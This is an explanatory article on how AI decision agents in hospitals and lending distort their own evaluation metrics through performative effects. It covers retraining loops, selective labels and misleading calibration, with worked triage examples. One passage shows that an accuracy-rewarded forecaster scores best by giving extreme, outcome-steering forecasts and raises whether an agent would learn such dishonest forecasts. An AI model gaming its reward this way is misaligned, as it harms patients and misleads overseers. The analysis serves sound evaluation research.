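# Evaluating AI decision agents whose decisions change the outcomes used to judge them

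## What goes wrong when a decision changes the outcome that is meant to judge it?

An AI decision agent is a system that chooses an action for a case, such as whether to give a patient extra care, approve a loan or fund a research project. It may act alone or recommend actions that people follow. Hospitals, lenders and funders often judge such an agent by a delayed outcome, an event that comes weeks or years after the decision, such as a death, a default or a successful project. This practice comes from ordinary forecasting, where it works well because a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain, but a decision agent does influence what follows. The causal effect of a prediction or decision on the outcome it concerns is called a performative effect. When there is one, the recorded outcomes reflect both how well the agent judged the case and how its action affected the case.

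Suppose a triage agent at a hospital with 1,000 patients flags 200 of them as being in danger of death. Under usual care, 60 of the flagged patients and 16 of the other 800 would die. The agent's precision, the share of flagged patients who die, would then be 30% (60 of 200), and its recall, the share of all deaths that it had flagged, would be 79% (60 of 76). But the hospital gives the flagged patients extra care, which prevents 30 deaths. A year later, the records show 30 deaths among the flagged patients and 16 among the rest, so precision has fallen to 15% (30 of 200) and recall to 65% (30 of 46). The agent looks worse on both measures, and a hospital with a rule about minimum performance might well switch it off, even though acting on its flags saved 30 lives.

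The opposite case is worse, because the agent's score improves when its decisions cause harm. The agent marks the same 200 patients, but this time as hopeless, and staff withdraw care from them. Of the 200, 120 die, and 16 of the other patients die as before. Precision rises to 60% and recall to 88%, both higher than under usual care. They rise because 60 patients die who would otherwise have lived, which increases total deaths from 76 to 136.

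Other measures have the same problem. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases by risk. Its standard measure is the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a case with the outcome got a higher score than a case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The triage agent only flags patients or leaves them unflagged, so many pairs of patients tie, and each tie counts as half. Its AUC is 0.82 under usual care, 0.74 after extra care and 0.89 after care is withdrawn.

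| | Usual care | Extra care for the flagged | Care withdrawn from the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 200 flagged | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Deaths among the 800 unflagged | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Total deaths | 76 | 46 | 136 |
| Precision | 30% | 15% | 60% |
| Recall | 79% | 65% | 88% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example of a well-calibrated model that predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients, 30% of whom have the event. Suppose the triage agent predicts a 30% risk of death for each flagged patient and 2% for everyone else, and these predictions are exactly right under usual care. If the flagged patients receive extra care, 15% of them die, and the agent seems to have overestimated their risk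 by a factor of two. If care is withdrawn from them instead, 60% die, and the agent seems to have underestimated their risk.

In the mirror case, a calibration check would at least show that something is wrong, which the other measures would not. But medical researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. The obvious repair, refitting the agent to the new records, would also be a mistake, because it would raise the predicted risk to 60% and make the patients look more hopeless than before.

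### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the problem by giving each patient a potential outcome for each possible decision. A flagged patient has one outcome under usual care, one under extra care and one with care withdrawn, and the decision determines which of them happens. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses Y(d) for the outcome under decision d and Y(D) for the recorded outcome, where D is the decision the institution actually made. The other outcomes never happen, so nobody can observe the effect of a decision on an individual, which is a difference between two potential outcomes. Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. Collecting more data does not remove it, as *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) explains, because each new case adds one observed outcome and at least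 one unobserved outcome.

In the triage example, we assume for now that extra care never kills anyone. Then the 200 flagged patients are 30 who die either way, 30 whom extra care saves, and 140 who survive either way. The hospital's records show 30 deaths and 170 survivors. Thirty of those survivors would have died without the flag, but nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 140. An analyst computing precision counts all 170 as false alarms.

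Even that breakdown assumes that the intervention never makes anyone worse off, which Liu and colleagues call monotonicity. If extra care saved 40 patients and killed ten others, say through the side effects of a drug, there would still be 60 deaths under usual care and 30 under extra care. Without monotonicity or a similar assumption, no amount of outcome data is enough to work out what share of the patients benefited. An evaluator can hope to learn only the average effect, here a fall in the death rate of flagged patients from 30% to 15%, and only with some way of learning the 30% rate under usual care.

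The row that stays at 16 in the table depends on another assumption of the standard framework, that one person's outcome does not depend on what happens to anyone else. This is doubtful on a ward with a fixed number of nurses. Extra attention for 200 patients comes partly from the attention that the other 800 would get, and some of those 800 may die as a result.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

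A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, while a self-defeating prediction makes it less likely, as when people heed a warning. The philosopher Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, observes that most bad news in medicine is meant to be self-defeating. For example, a woman learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which brings a high risk of breast cancer, has a double mastectomy, and does not get the cancer. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same effect in a model that predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and an evaluator counts the prediction as an error, so better treatment makes the model look less accurate. *Performative paternalism*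 discusses the same problem in COVID-19 models, whose forecasts were supposed to prompt countermeasures that could then make the forecasts wrong.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate a self-fulfilling prediction with a hypothetical model that decides who is a candidate for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. When engineers retrain the model on several years of such cases, its prediction for the next patient of this kind drops to 0%. ECMO may have improved a good deal in the meantime, but the hospital cannot find out because it has no transplant patients on the machine.

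The triage agent marks the same 200 patients in both versions of the story, but the hospital responds differently. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. A high predicted risk of readmission leads to a follow-up visit that prevents the readmission, while a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment. Inspecting either model's code and training data may not reveal whether its predictions make the predicted outcome more or less likely, because that depends on what people do with them.

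Mertens distinguishes two kinds of self-fulfilling prediction: transformative predictions, which change the outcome, and operative predictions, which change only how it comes about, because it would have happened anyway. Mertens therefore argues that it is too narrow to define a self-fulfilling prediction as a false one that came true because it was used. Of the 120 deaths after the withdrawal of care, 60 would have occurred under usual care too (assuming that withdrawal rescues nobody), and the other 60 would not. Each of the 120 patients received a bad prognosis, lost care and died, so a doctor who reviews the charts cannot tell which deaths are which, and no mistake ever comes to light. Mertens concludes that such predictions stop people from learning, and the example supports this, since all 120 deaths look like successes for the agent.

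### Altered outcomes, unobserved outcomes and outside drift

Two other problems look much like this one and call for different remedies.

One problem is that a decision can prevent anyone from seeing the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such data estimates whether an event is likely for a person about whom a human decision-maker had already made a prediction, rather than for any given person. A lender's repayment data, for example, cover only applicants whom a loan officer already trusted.

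This can do damage even without a performative effect. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves it with a small example, put here in terms of loans. Everybody in the population would repay, whatever the lender does. Applicants come in two types, 90% of one and 10% of the other, and the lender's model is so crude that it can only favour the rarer type or treat the two alike. If the lender had outcomes for everybody, the best-fitting model would treat them alike. But a lender that starts with even a slight preference for the rarer type lends only to that type, sees every loan repaid, and ends up with the strongest preference the model allows when it refits the model. The model now rates the other 90% as terrible risks, and no loan record contradicts it because none of them received a loan. The example is contrived, since any sensible model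 could also favour the common type, but it shows that the error can be as large as the model allows even when every recorded outcome is genuine.

In the lender's file, the outcomes for refused applicants are blank, and an honest analyst will at least notice that. The missing data are harder to notice in the hospital's file because every patient has an outcome. For flagged patients, the file records the outcome under extra care in the column where the analyst expects the outcome under usual care.

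Some cases fall between a selected sample and an altered outcome. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, the defendant cannot fail to appear in court. An evaluator can leave such defendants out, which produces a selected sample, or record them as "did not fail to appear", which alters the outcome and makes the risk score look too pessimistic. Lenders often face both problems. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish a loop in which the training data come to contain only approved loans from one in which the bank approves a loan at a higher interest rate and the rate itself makes default more likely.

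The remaining source of confusion is drift unrelated to the agent, such as an aging population, a new drug or a recession. Suppose the hospital never showed anyone the flags, and a better antibiotic halved every patient's risk. Deaths among the flagged would fall from 60 to 30, and precision from 30% to 15%, just as they did with extra care. Recall offers a hint here, because deaths among the unflagged also halve, from 16 to 8, and recall stays at 79%. But an antibiotic that helped only the sickest patients could reproduce the extra-care figures exactly, and then the data on deaths and flags could not distinguish between the two explanations.

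Outside drift is a good reason to retrain the agent, but a performative effect is not. If the antibiotic will remain in use, 15% is the true risk of the flagged patients and the agent should learn it. If the 15% is due to the extra care, retraining removes the cause of the improvement. Suppose the hospital flags everyone above a 20% risk. The next year, the retrained agent would put 200 similar patients at 15%, so they would not be flagged or get the extra care, and deaths would return to 60.

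### Three things a score can measure

Evaluators can avoid much of the confusion by stating which potential outcome a prediction is about. Clinical prediction has long been vague on this. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) lists four meanings of a patient's "risk" when treatment may start later, including the risk whether or not treatment starts and the risk if it never starts. QRISK3, a British calculator for heart attack and stroke, estimates the risk whether or not treatment starts, because its developers began with people who were not taking statins and ignored any statins they started later. A doctor who reads the result as the risk without statins will therefore underestimate that risk and may fail to prescribe statins.

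For a decision agent, three quantities are worth keeping apart.

**Baseline forecast accuracy** is how well the agent predicts what would happen under usual practice, without its own influence. For the triage agent, this means how well it identifies patients who would be in danger if the hospital carried on as before. Its precision is 30% and its recall is 79%. These remain the relevant figures after the hospital starts to act on the agent's flags, but the hospital can no longer calculate them directly from its records.

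**Forecast accuracy given the action taken** is how well the agent predicts what happens once the decision has had its effect. Families want this from a prognosis, as do managers planning next month's beds. To do well on it, an agent must forecast both the danger to the patient and the effect of the action.

**Policy value** compares the average outcome when the agent decides with the average under a stated alternative, so it shows whether people are better off with the agent. Compared with usual care, the triage agent in the example prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 patients, and its mirror causes 60.

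The ordinary scores after deployment measure none of these. A precision of 15% sets a forecast about usual care against deaths under extra care.

Adding a rival agent to the example shows how far apart the three can be. The rival also flags 200 of the 1,000 patients for extra care. It is worse at spotting danger, since 50 of its flagged patients would die under usual care, against 60 for the triage agent. But it is better at finding people whom extra care can help. It flags the 30 patients whom the triage agent saves and ten of the 16 whom the triage agent missed, and extra care saves all 40, so ten of its flagged patients die and 26 of the others. In this example, the rival forecasts a 5% death rate for its flagged patients with extra care, the triage agent still forecasts 30%, and the mirror agent is the refitted one that forecasts 60%.

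| | Triage agent | Mirror agent | Rival agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 76 who would die under usual care | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Forecast death rate among the flagged | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Actual death rate among the flagged | 15% | 60% | 5% |
| Total deaths | 46 | 136 | 36 |
| Recall after deployment | 65% | 88% | 28% |

The triage agent beats the rival on baseline forecast accuracy and ties with the mirror agent, because the triage and mirror agents flag the same people. When accuracy is measured given the action taken, the rival and the mirror agent are exactly right about the patients they flag, and the triage agent is off by a factor of two. The rival has the best policy value, with 36 deaths, followed by the triage agent with 46 and the mirror agent with 136. Precision and recall after deployment rank the three agents in the reverse order of lives saved.

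Whether that reversal occurs depends on how much the action changes the outcome. If extra care had prevented two deaths instead of 30, the triage agent's precision would have fallen only from 30% to 29% and its recall from 79% to 78%, so the ordinary scores would have been close to its baseline accuracy. The size of the effect in a given field has to be measured.

The rival's advantage comes from a distinction that Liu and colleagues draw between targeting people by their baseline risk and targeting them by the effect of the intervention on them. With room for only 200 patients, the hospital prevents the most deaths by choosing the patients whose risk of death falls most with extra care, who may not be the ones in most danger. One could argue that a hospital owes something to the patients in greatest danger even where it can do less for them. Liu and colleagues accept that giving these patients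 priority can be a legitimate aim, but want institutions to state it openly. Adopting that aim would change what counts as a good outcome when calculating the policy value, but it would not make accuracy a suitable measure.

High baseline accuracy also doesn't establish a policy's value when the agent will change the practice on which its forecasts depend. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of deaths from pneumonia, built to find low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk. This forecast was correct under usual practice, because these patients had often received effective intensive hospital care. Sending them home because of the forecast would have taken away the care that made it correct.

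The gap runs the other way as well, since an agent can decide well on poor forecasts. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that what counts in choosing an action is the ranking of the options, and accurate estimates of their effects are not necessary for that. Imagine an agent that thinks extra care will lower a patient's risk of death from 50% to 45%, when in fact it lowers it from 30% to 15%. Both forecasts are badly off and the choice is right. (If extra care is scarce, the agent must also rank the patients correctly against each other, which is harder.)

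Medical guidance has moved some way towards this separation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats clinical utility (whether a model leads to better decisions on average) as a separate domain from discrimination and calibration. Policy value depends on the people who use the agent as well as on the agent itself. Liu and colleagues note that a tool with perfect predictions of treatment effects changes nothing if staff ignore it, and they cite a large pilot in which caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

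Policy value also has to be stated relative to a specific alternative. The triage agent saves 30 lives compared with usual care, but ten more patients die under it than under the rival. Without an agent, a hospital would rely on its nurses' judgement or a written rule rather than treat patients at random, so that is usually the comparison that matters to whoever decides on the purchase. A hospital that uses the triage agent can count its 46 deaths, but it has no record of the 76 that would have occurred under usual care. To estimate that number, someone must either withhold the flags from a randomly chosen group of patients or reconstruct it from past decisions, using assumptions that may not hold.

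## What does the theory of performative prediction explain?

Economists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning existed. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he reasoned that people act on a forecast that carries authority, their actions change the economy, and the forecast is then no longer valid. He thought this distinguished all predictions about society from predictions about nature.

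In 1954, Herbert Simon published a reply about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published one about prices. All three accepted that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, and asked whether some forecast would come true anyway. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows a forecast of p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true if R(p) = p. On a square graph of R, with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If R is continuous, meaning the curve has no jumps, that is enough to prove that the curve meets the diagonal somewhere and that the forecast at that point comes true.

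Suppose hospital staff give a group of patients less care when its forecast risk of death is higher, so that a forecast of p leads to a death rate of 0.2 + 0.6p. Without a forecast, staff act as they would on a forecast of zero, and 20% of the patients die. An analyst who fits a forecast to records of these deaths will predict 20%, which raises the death rate to 32%. Refitting the forecast to each new year's records gives 32%, then 39.2%, then 43.5%, and the forecast eventually settles at 50%. It is then perfectly calibrated, because 50 of every 100 patients die, but 30 of those deaths are due to the forecast.

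### Stable and optimal models

The theory of machine learning left this problem out until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave it a general form. A learning algorithm normally looks for the model with the lowest average error, or loss, on one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), then D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once the model is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

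PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with each case z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss and E is the average. θ appears twice because the model affects both the forecasts and the outcomes that evaluators compare them with.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data would not change it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the data its own deployment would produce. Under ordinary conditions, where D is the same for every model, any model that meets one definition also meets the other.

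In the hospital example, repeated retraining leads to the stable forecast of 50%, which is the least accurate forecast available. If the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the performative risk of a forecast p is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. The risk is lowest, at 0.2, for the two extreme forecasts. If the hospital forecasts a 0% chance of death, 20% of the patients die, and if it forecasts 100%, 80% die. Both forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points, but they score better than the calibrated one because they make the outcome easier to predict. (A later section covers whether an agent rewarded for accuracy would learn to give such dishonest forecasts.) Performative risk accounts for the model's influence but still measures accuracy, not benefit to patients, so it rates the two extremes as equally good even though four times as many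 patients die under one as under the other.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into a part from learning, which means predicting well under current conditions, and a part from steering, which means changing those conditions. Suppose the hospital has settled at 50% and an analyst proposes a forecast of zero instead. On the current records, where half the patients die, the new forecast has a squared error of 0.5, twice that of the old one. Using it would lower the death rate to 20% and its error to 0.2. This 0.3 reduction in error is the effect of steering. An analyst who compares the two forecasts on existing records will reject the new one, even though it would be more accurate in use and would save 30 lives in every 100.

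Checking the 50% forecast against its own results won't reveal the problem either. Imagine a second hospital, whose patients are so ill that half of them die whatever anyone predicts. Its forecast is also 50%, so its records look the same as the first hospital's, and no test based on those records can distinguish the two. Yet the forecast caused more than half of the deaths in the first hospital and none in the second. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points, because the data there never contradict the model. To distinguish the two hospitals, someone has to change the forecast. A forecast of 40% would lower the death rate to 44% in the first hospital and leave it at 50% in the second. The first hospital's older records do show the death rate rising from 20% to 50% as the forecasts rose, but its managers could easily conclude that the patients had been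 getting sicker.

Stability is much easier to establish than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that stability is a property of a single model, so the deployer can confirm it by refitting to the data the model produces. To confirm that a model is optimal, the deployer would need to know how every alternative model would perform on the data it would itself produce, and most of those data don't exist.

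### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions on the loss and the data.

The distribution of the data must not change too much when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The data are ε-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε. In the hospital example ε is 0.6, because raising the forecast by ten percentage points causes six more deaths per hundred patients.

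The loss must also be smooth, with a constant β. Training follows the slope of the loss, and smoothness means that a change in the data or the parameters changes this slope by at most β times as much. Finally, the loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a constant γ everywhere. If the loss were nearly flat around its minimum, many models would fit almost equally well, and a tiny change in the data could move the best fit a long way.

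Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so in the hospital example the factor is 0.6, and the distance from 50% shrinks from 30 points to 18, then 10.8, then 6.5. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one, but only if the performative effect is mild. At the strength assumed in the hospital example, the optimal model is as far from the stable one as the scale allows.

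These conditions are hard to meet. The loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters, let alone strongly convex. The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when it is deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as an environment without memory, which reacts to each model as if it were the first. A ward where staff trust the agent a little more each year violates this assumption. Some later work covers environments with memory.

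Hospitals and lenders often break the sensitivity condition in a simpler way, by acting on a threshold. The triage hospital in the previous section gives extra care above a predicted risk of 20%. Retraining lowered the prediction for 200 flagged patients from 30% to 15%, so extra care stopped and deaths rose from 30 back to 60. Retraining on those deaths raises the prediction to 30% again, care resumes, and the cycle repeats. No forecast is stable, because any prediction above 20% leads to a death rate of 15% and any other prediction leads to 30%. The curve that Simon would have drawn therefore jumps over the diagonal without touching it. On average, 45 patients die each year, compared with 30 if the hospital had never retrained the agent.

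### Early findings on updating deployed models

In 2020 two groups studied what this means for medical models that hospitals update in use. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analysed "naive updating", which means fitting a new risk score to recent records and replacing the old one with it. The paper assumed that a higher score leads to more intervention and that intervention lowers the risk. A high score this year then produces a low recorded risk, which produces a low score next year, so the scores swing around a single fixed point.

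Whether the swings die out depends on how strongly patients' risk responds to the score. Suppose the hospital gives care in proportion to the score, and a score of p leads to a death rate of 0.30 − 0.5p. Starting from 30%, the next scores are 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching a fixed point of 20%. If each extra point on the score lowered the risk by more than a point, the scores would end up alternating between two values, even though the risk never jumps abruptly as the score changes. Liley and colleagues also showed that the fixed point, where there is one, generally isn't the score that prevents the most harm with the resources available.

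They give the example of influenza. High risk in an unvaccinated population leads to widespread vaccination. A score fitted afterwards shows low risk, which makes vaccination seem unnecessary. They also show that a new score may be more accurate than the old one in the absence of interventions but look worse in use, leading a hospital to keep the inferior score. They therefore thought that a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration to let developers update models as long as they monitored performance could be seriously flawed.

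One alternative they examined is to keep the old score, act on it, and then fit a new score to the risk that remains. Each score then has a clear meaning, because it predicts the risk after staff have acted on the earlier scores. In a simplified case, this brings all patients towards the same level of risk, at a cost that may be arbitrarily high. In other plausible cases, the scores behave chaotically. They also suggested a holdout, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) develops that idea and warns that patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute.

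Liley and colleagues mainly studied self-defeating warnings. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated self-fulfilling ones, using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom had died. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, and the simulated clinician believed the prediction, the researchers changed the record to a death, as if the patient had received palliative care instead of treatment. Without this feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on the first two years and never updated, but with the feedback, the model that was never updated did better.

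In another run, the model began with a false positive rate of 20%, wrongly predicting death for a fifth of the survivors. Adam and colleagues reset its alarm threshold after every update to hold the rate at 20%, but the altered records hid the additional false alarms, and the true rate kept rising over about 50 updates. The AUC hardly moved, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. Training only on the latest records made the problem worse, and scepticism among the clinicians reduced it considerably. The simulation assumes that patients always die when clinicians believe a prediction of death. This is surely too pessimistic, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

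### Outcome performativity

Later research has often made progress by assuming more about how a decision affects the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. The bank could perhaps account for this by predicting the risk of default at each interest rate. Applicants who rearrange their finances to suit the model are harder to account for, because the model then also changes the features it uses to predict.

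*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) develops a theory for the easier case, called outcome performativity, in which a decision changes the outcome of the individual it concerns but not who turns up or their features. The paper's example is a system that warns American schools about students who may not graduate. A warning brings extra help, which may change whether a student graduates but can't change the student's earlier test scores. In this setting, a fixed function p*(x, decision) gives the probability of the outcome for a case with features x under each possible decision. For the flagged patients in the triage example, p* is 30% under usual care, 15% with extra care and 60% with care withdrawn.

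Modeling p* removes the circularity. The hospital that kept starting and stopping extra care was refitting a single estimate of death risk while its patients' treatment kept changing. A model of p* gives one estimate for usual care and another for extra care, and each year's death rate matches the estimate for the care the patients received. Retraining then leaves the estimates unchanged unless something outside the hospital has changed.

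The theory also shows where forecasting and steering conflict. Suppose that withdrawing care led to death in 95% of cases instead of 60%. If the goal is accurate forecasts, the best decision is to withdraw care. A forecast of 95% would then have an expected squared error of about 0.05, compared with 0.13 for a forecast of 15% under extra care. Extra care is the best decision if the goal is to prevent deaths. Both answers follow from the same p* and differ only because of the loss the designer chose. In Perdomo and colleagues' original framework, the designer had to choose the loss before training and retrain from scratch if the objective changed.

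Kim and Perdomo prove that p*, which may be far too complex to learn, always has a simpler substitute, called a "performative omnipredictor". For every loss in a chosen collection, including losses that contradict each other, the substitute leads to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class. How complex it has to be depends on the losses and the rules, not on how complicated the real world is.

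Learning such a predictor requires data in which decisions were assigned at random. In ordinary hospital records, the patients who got extra care are mostly those who were in greater danger, so a model trained on them cannot separate the effect of care from the reasons for giving it. If care is assigned by chance, the groups are alike on average. Kim and Perdomo prove that standard supervised learning is then enough, with the decision as one more input. The number of cases required grows moderately with the precision wanted and the number of possible decisions, and only logarithmically with the number of candidate rules. Unlike the convergence theorem, this result holds however large or abrupt the performative effect is, so it still applies with a threshold at 20%.

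That is a strong result, but getting the data requires randomly assigning real care or real loans. It also assumes that a decision about one patient does not affect the others, which is doubtful on a ward with too few nurses. If that assumption fails, p* is no longer a fixed function of the patient and the decision.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The 1954 proofs don't cover the hospital with a threshold, because its response is not continuous. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that calibrated forecasts are possible even there, and that an algorithm can find them efficiently if it may choose its forecasts partly at random. The proof uses existing algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they also stay calibrated when patients and doctors react to forecasts.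 The forecasts can also be multicalibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies within many subgroups as well as overall.

In the hospital example, such an agent would predict a 20% risk of death for a random third of the 200 patients and very slightly more for the others. The first group, about 67 patients, are not above the threshold, so they get no extra care, and 20 of them die. The other 133 get extra care, and 20 of them die too. In total, 40 of the 200 patients die, which matches the agent's 20% prediction. An analyst who groups similar forecasts together, as calibration checks normally do, will conclude that the agent is well calibrated. But if all 200 patients had received extra care, 30 would have died instead of 40.

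Perdomo gives an even starker example, which shows that calibration may be useless as a guide to accuracy. In it, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is 0.5 or lower, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. An agent can be calibrated to any desired precision by mixing forecasts of 0.5 with forecasts very slightly above 0.5. The event is then as likely to happen as not, and the forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes. Their squared error is 0.25, the highest possible for any forecast here, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 would make the outcome almost certain and have an error of only 0.01.

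Calibration is connected to the earlier theory because it leads to stability. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo proves that a forecaster that is multicalibrated with respect to a class of models is also performatively stable with respect to that class, so no model in the class fits the resulting data better. An evaluator who demands ever stricter calibration on deployment data is therefore asking for a stable model, and may get one like the 50% forecast.

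### Errors that carry over from one model to the next

Most of this theory assumes unlimited data. In practice, each model is trained on a finite sample, and its errors affect the data for the next one. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the resulting uncertainty, extending a method for repeated retraining that they first presented in 2025. For a model with one parameter, the feedback strength is how much the next model's parameter changes when the current one's changes by one unit. The variance after each round is the ordinary sampling variance plus the square of the feedback strength times the previous round's variance.

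In the example with a death rate of 0.2 + 0.6p, the feedback strength is 0.6. Once the forecasts have settled, the total variance is 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.56, times the sampling variance, so the margin of error should be 25% wider than the usual formula gives. A 95% confidence interval calculated with the usual formula will contain the true value only about 88% of the time.

Gao and colleagues tested their method in four simulated settings. In the two lending settings, higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers, so the model changes who applies. In the education setting, based on a study of American students, predictions decide who gets support. In the fourth setting, a program sends questions to a fast or a slow mode of a small language model and learns from the best answers. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the stable model.

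| Setting | Feedback strength | Interval from the first model only | Retraining, ignoring inherited errors | Retraining, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.01 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Student support | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model routing | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The intervals after retraining are widened to allow for the remaining distance to the stable model, so several of them contain it more than 95% of the time. Inherited errors made a clear difference only when feedback was strong. Stopping after the first model was a much more serious mistake, and in the lending market with strong feedback it produced intervals that almost always missed the stable model.

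An institution rarely knows its feedback strength in advance. Gao and colleagues estimate it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and observing how the data change, much as a forecast of 40% would have revealed the problem with the hospital's 50% forecast. Their intervals are for the model that retraining will settle on, and would be just as narrow even if that model were the one that causes 30 deaths in every 100 patients.

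## When does accuracy after deployment mislead?

A harmful model can look accurate after a single deployment, without retraining. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to give it to fewer people. The centre decides to keep it for the patients expected to live longest, for whom the side effects seem worth bearing. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts from tumour growth rate whether a patient will be alive in six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them.

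Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The new policy takes radiotherapy away from patients with fast-growing tumours, the only ones who benefit, so 20 more patients die within six months. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

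Some real prognostic scores encourage this kind of reasoning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

### Harmful and self-fulfilling models

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients has a worse expected outcome under the model's treatment policy than under the earlier one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is the same as before or higher. Under this definition, unlike the usual one, even a model that everyone ignores is self-fulfilling, because its AUC doesn't change.

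The paper's main result is that a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling in a very simple setting. The treatment and the outcome are both yes-or-no, and a single feature, such as fast or slow growth, divides the patients into two groups. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so one group is treated and the other is not. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

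Under these conditions, treatment changes for only one of the two groups. The model is harmful if that group loses a treatment that helped it or gains one that hurts it. The effect on the AUC depends on the gap between the groups. For a yes-or-no feature, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC is the average of sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, the share of cases without the outcome that the model leaves unflagged. This can be rewritten as

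AUC = ½ + p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / [2r(1 − r)],

where p is the share of patients in the group with the higher forecast, r₁ and r₀ are the outcome rates in that group and the other one, and r is the overall rate. If only one group's rate changes, the AUC rises when the gap r₁ − r₀ widens and falls when it narrows. The gap can widen because the outcome becomes more common in the group with the higher forecast, or because it becomes rarer in the other group. Either change may be good or bad for patients.

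So if treatment makes the outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC cannot fall. For example, if a hospital reserves an effective but scarce treatment for the patients most likely to survive, its model's AUC will never drop. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the AUC rises because the patients who lose the treatment do worse.

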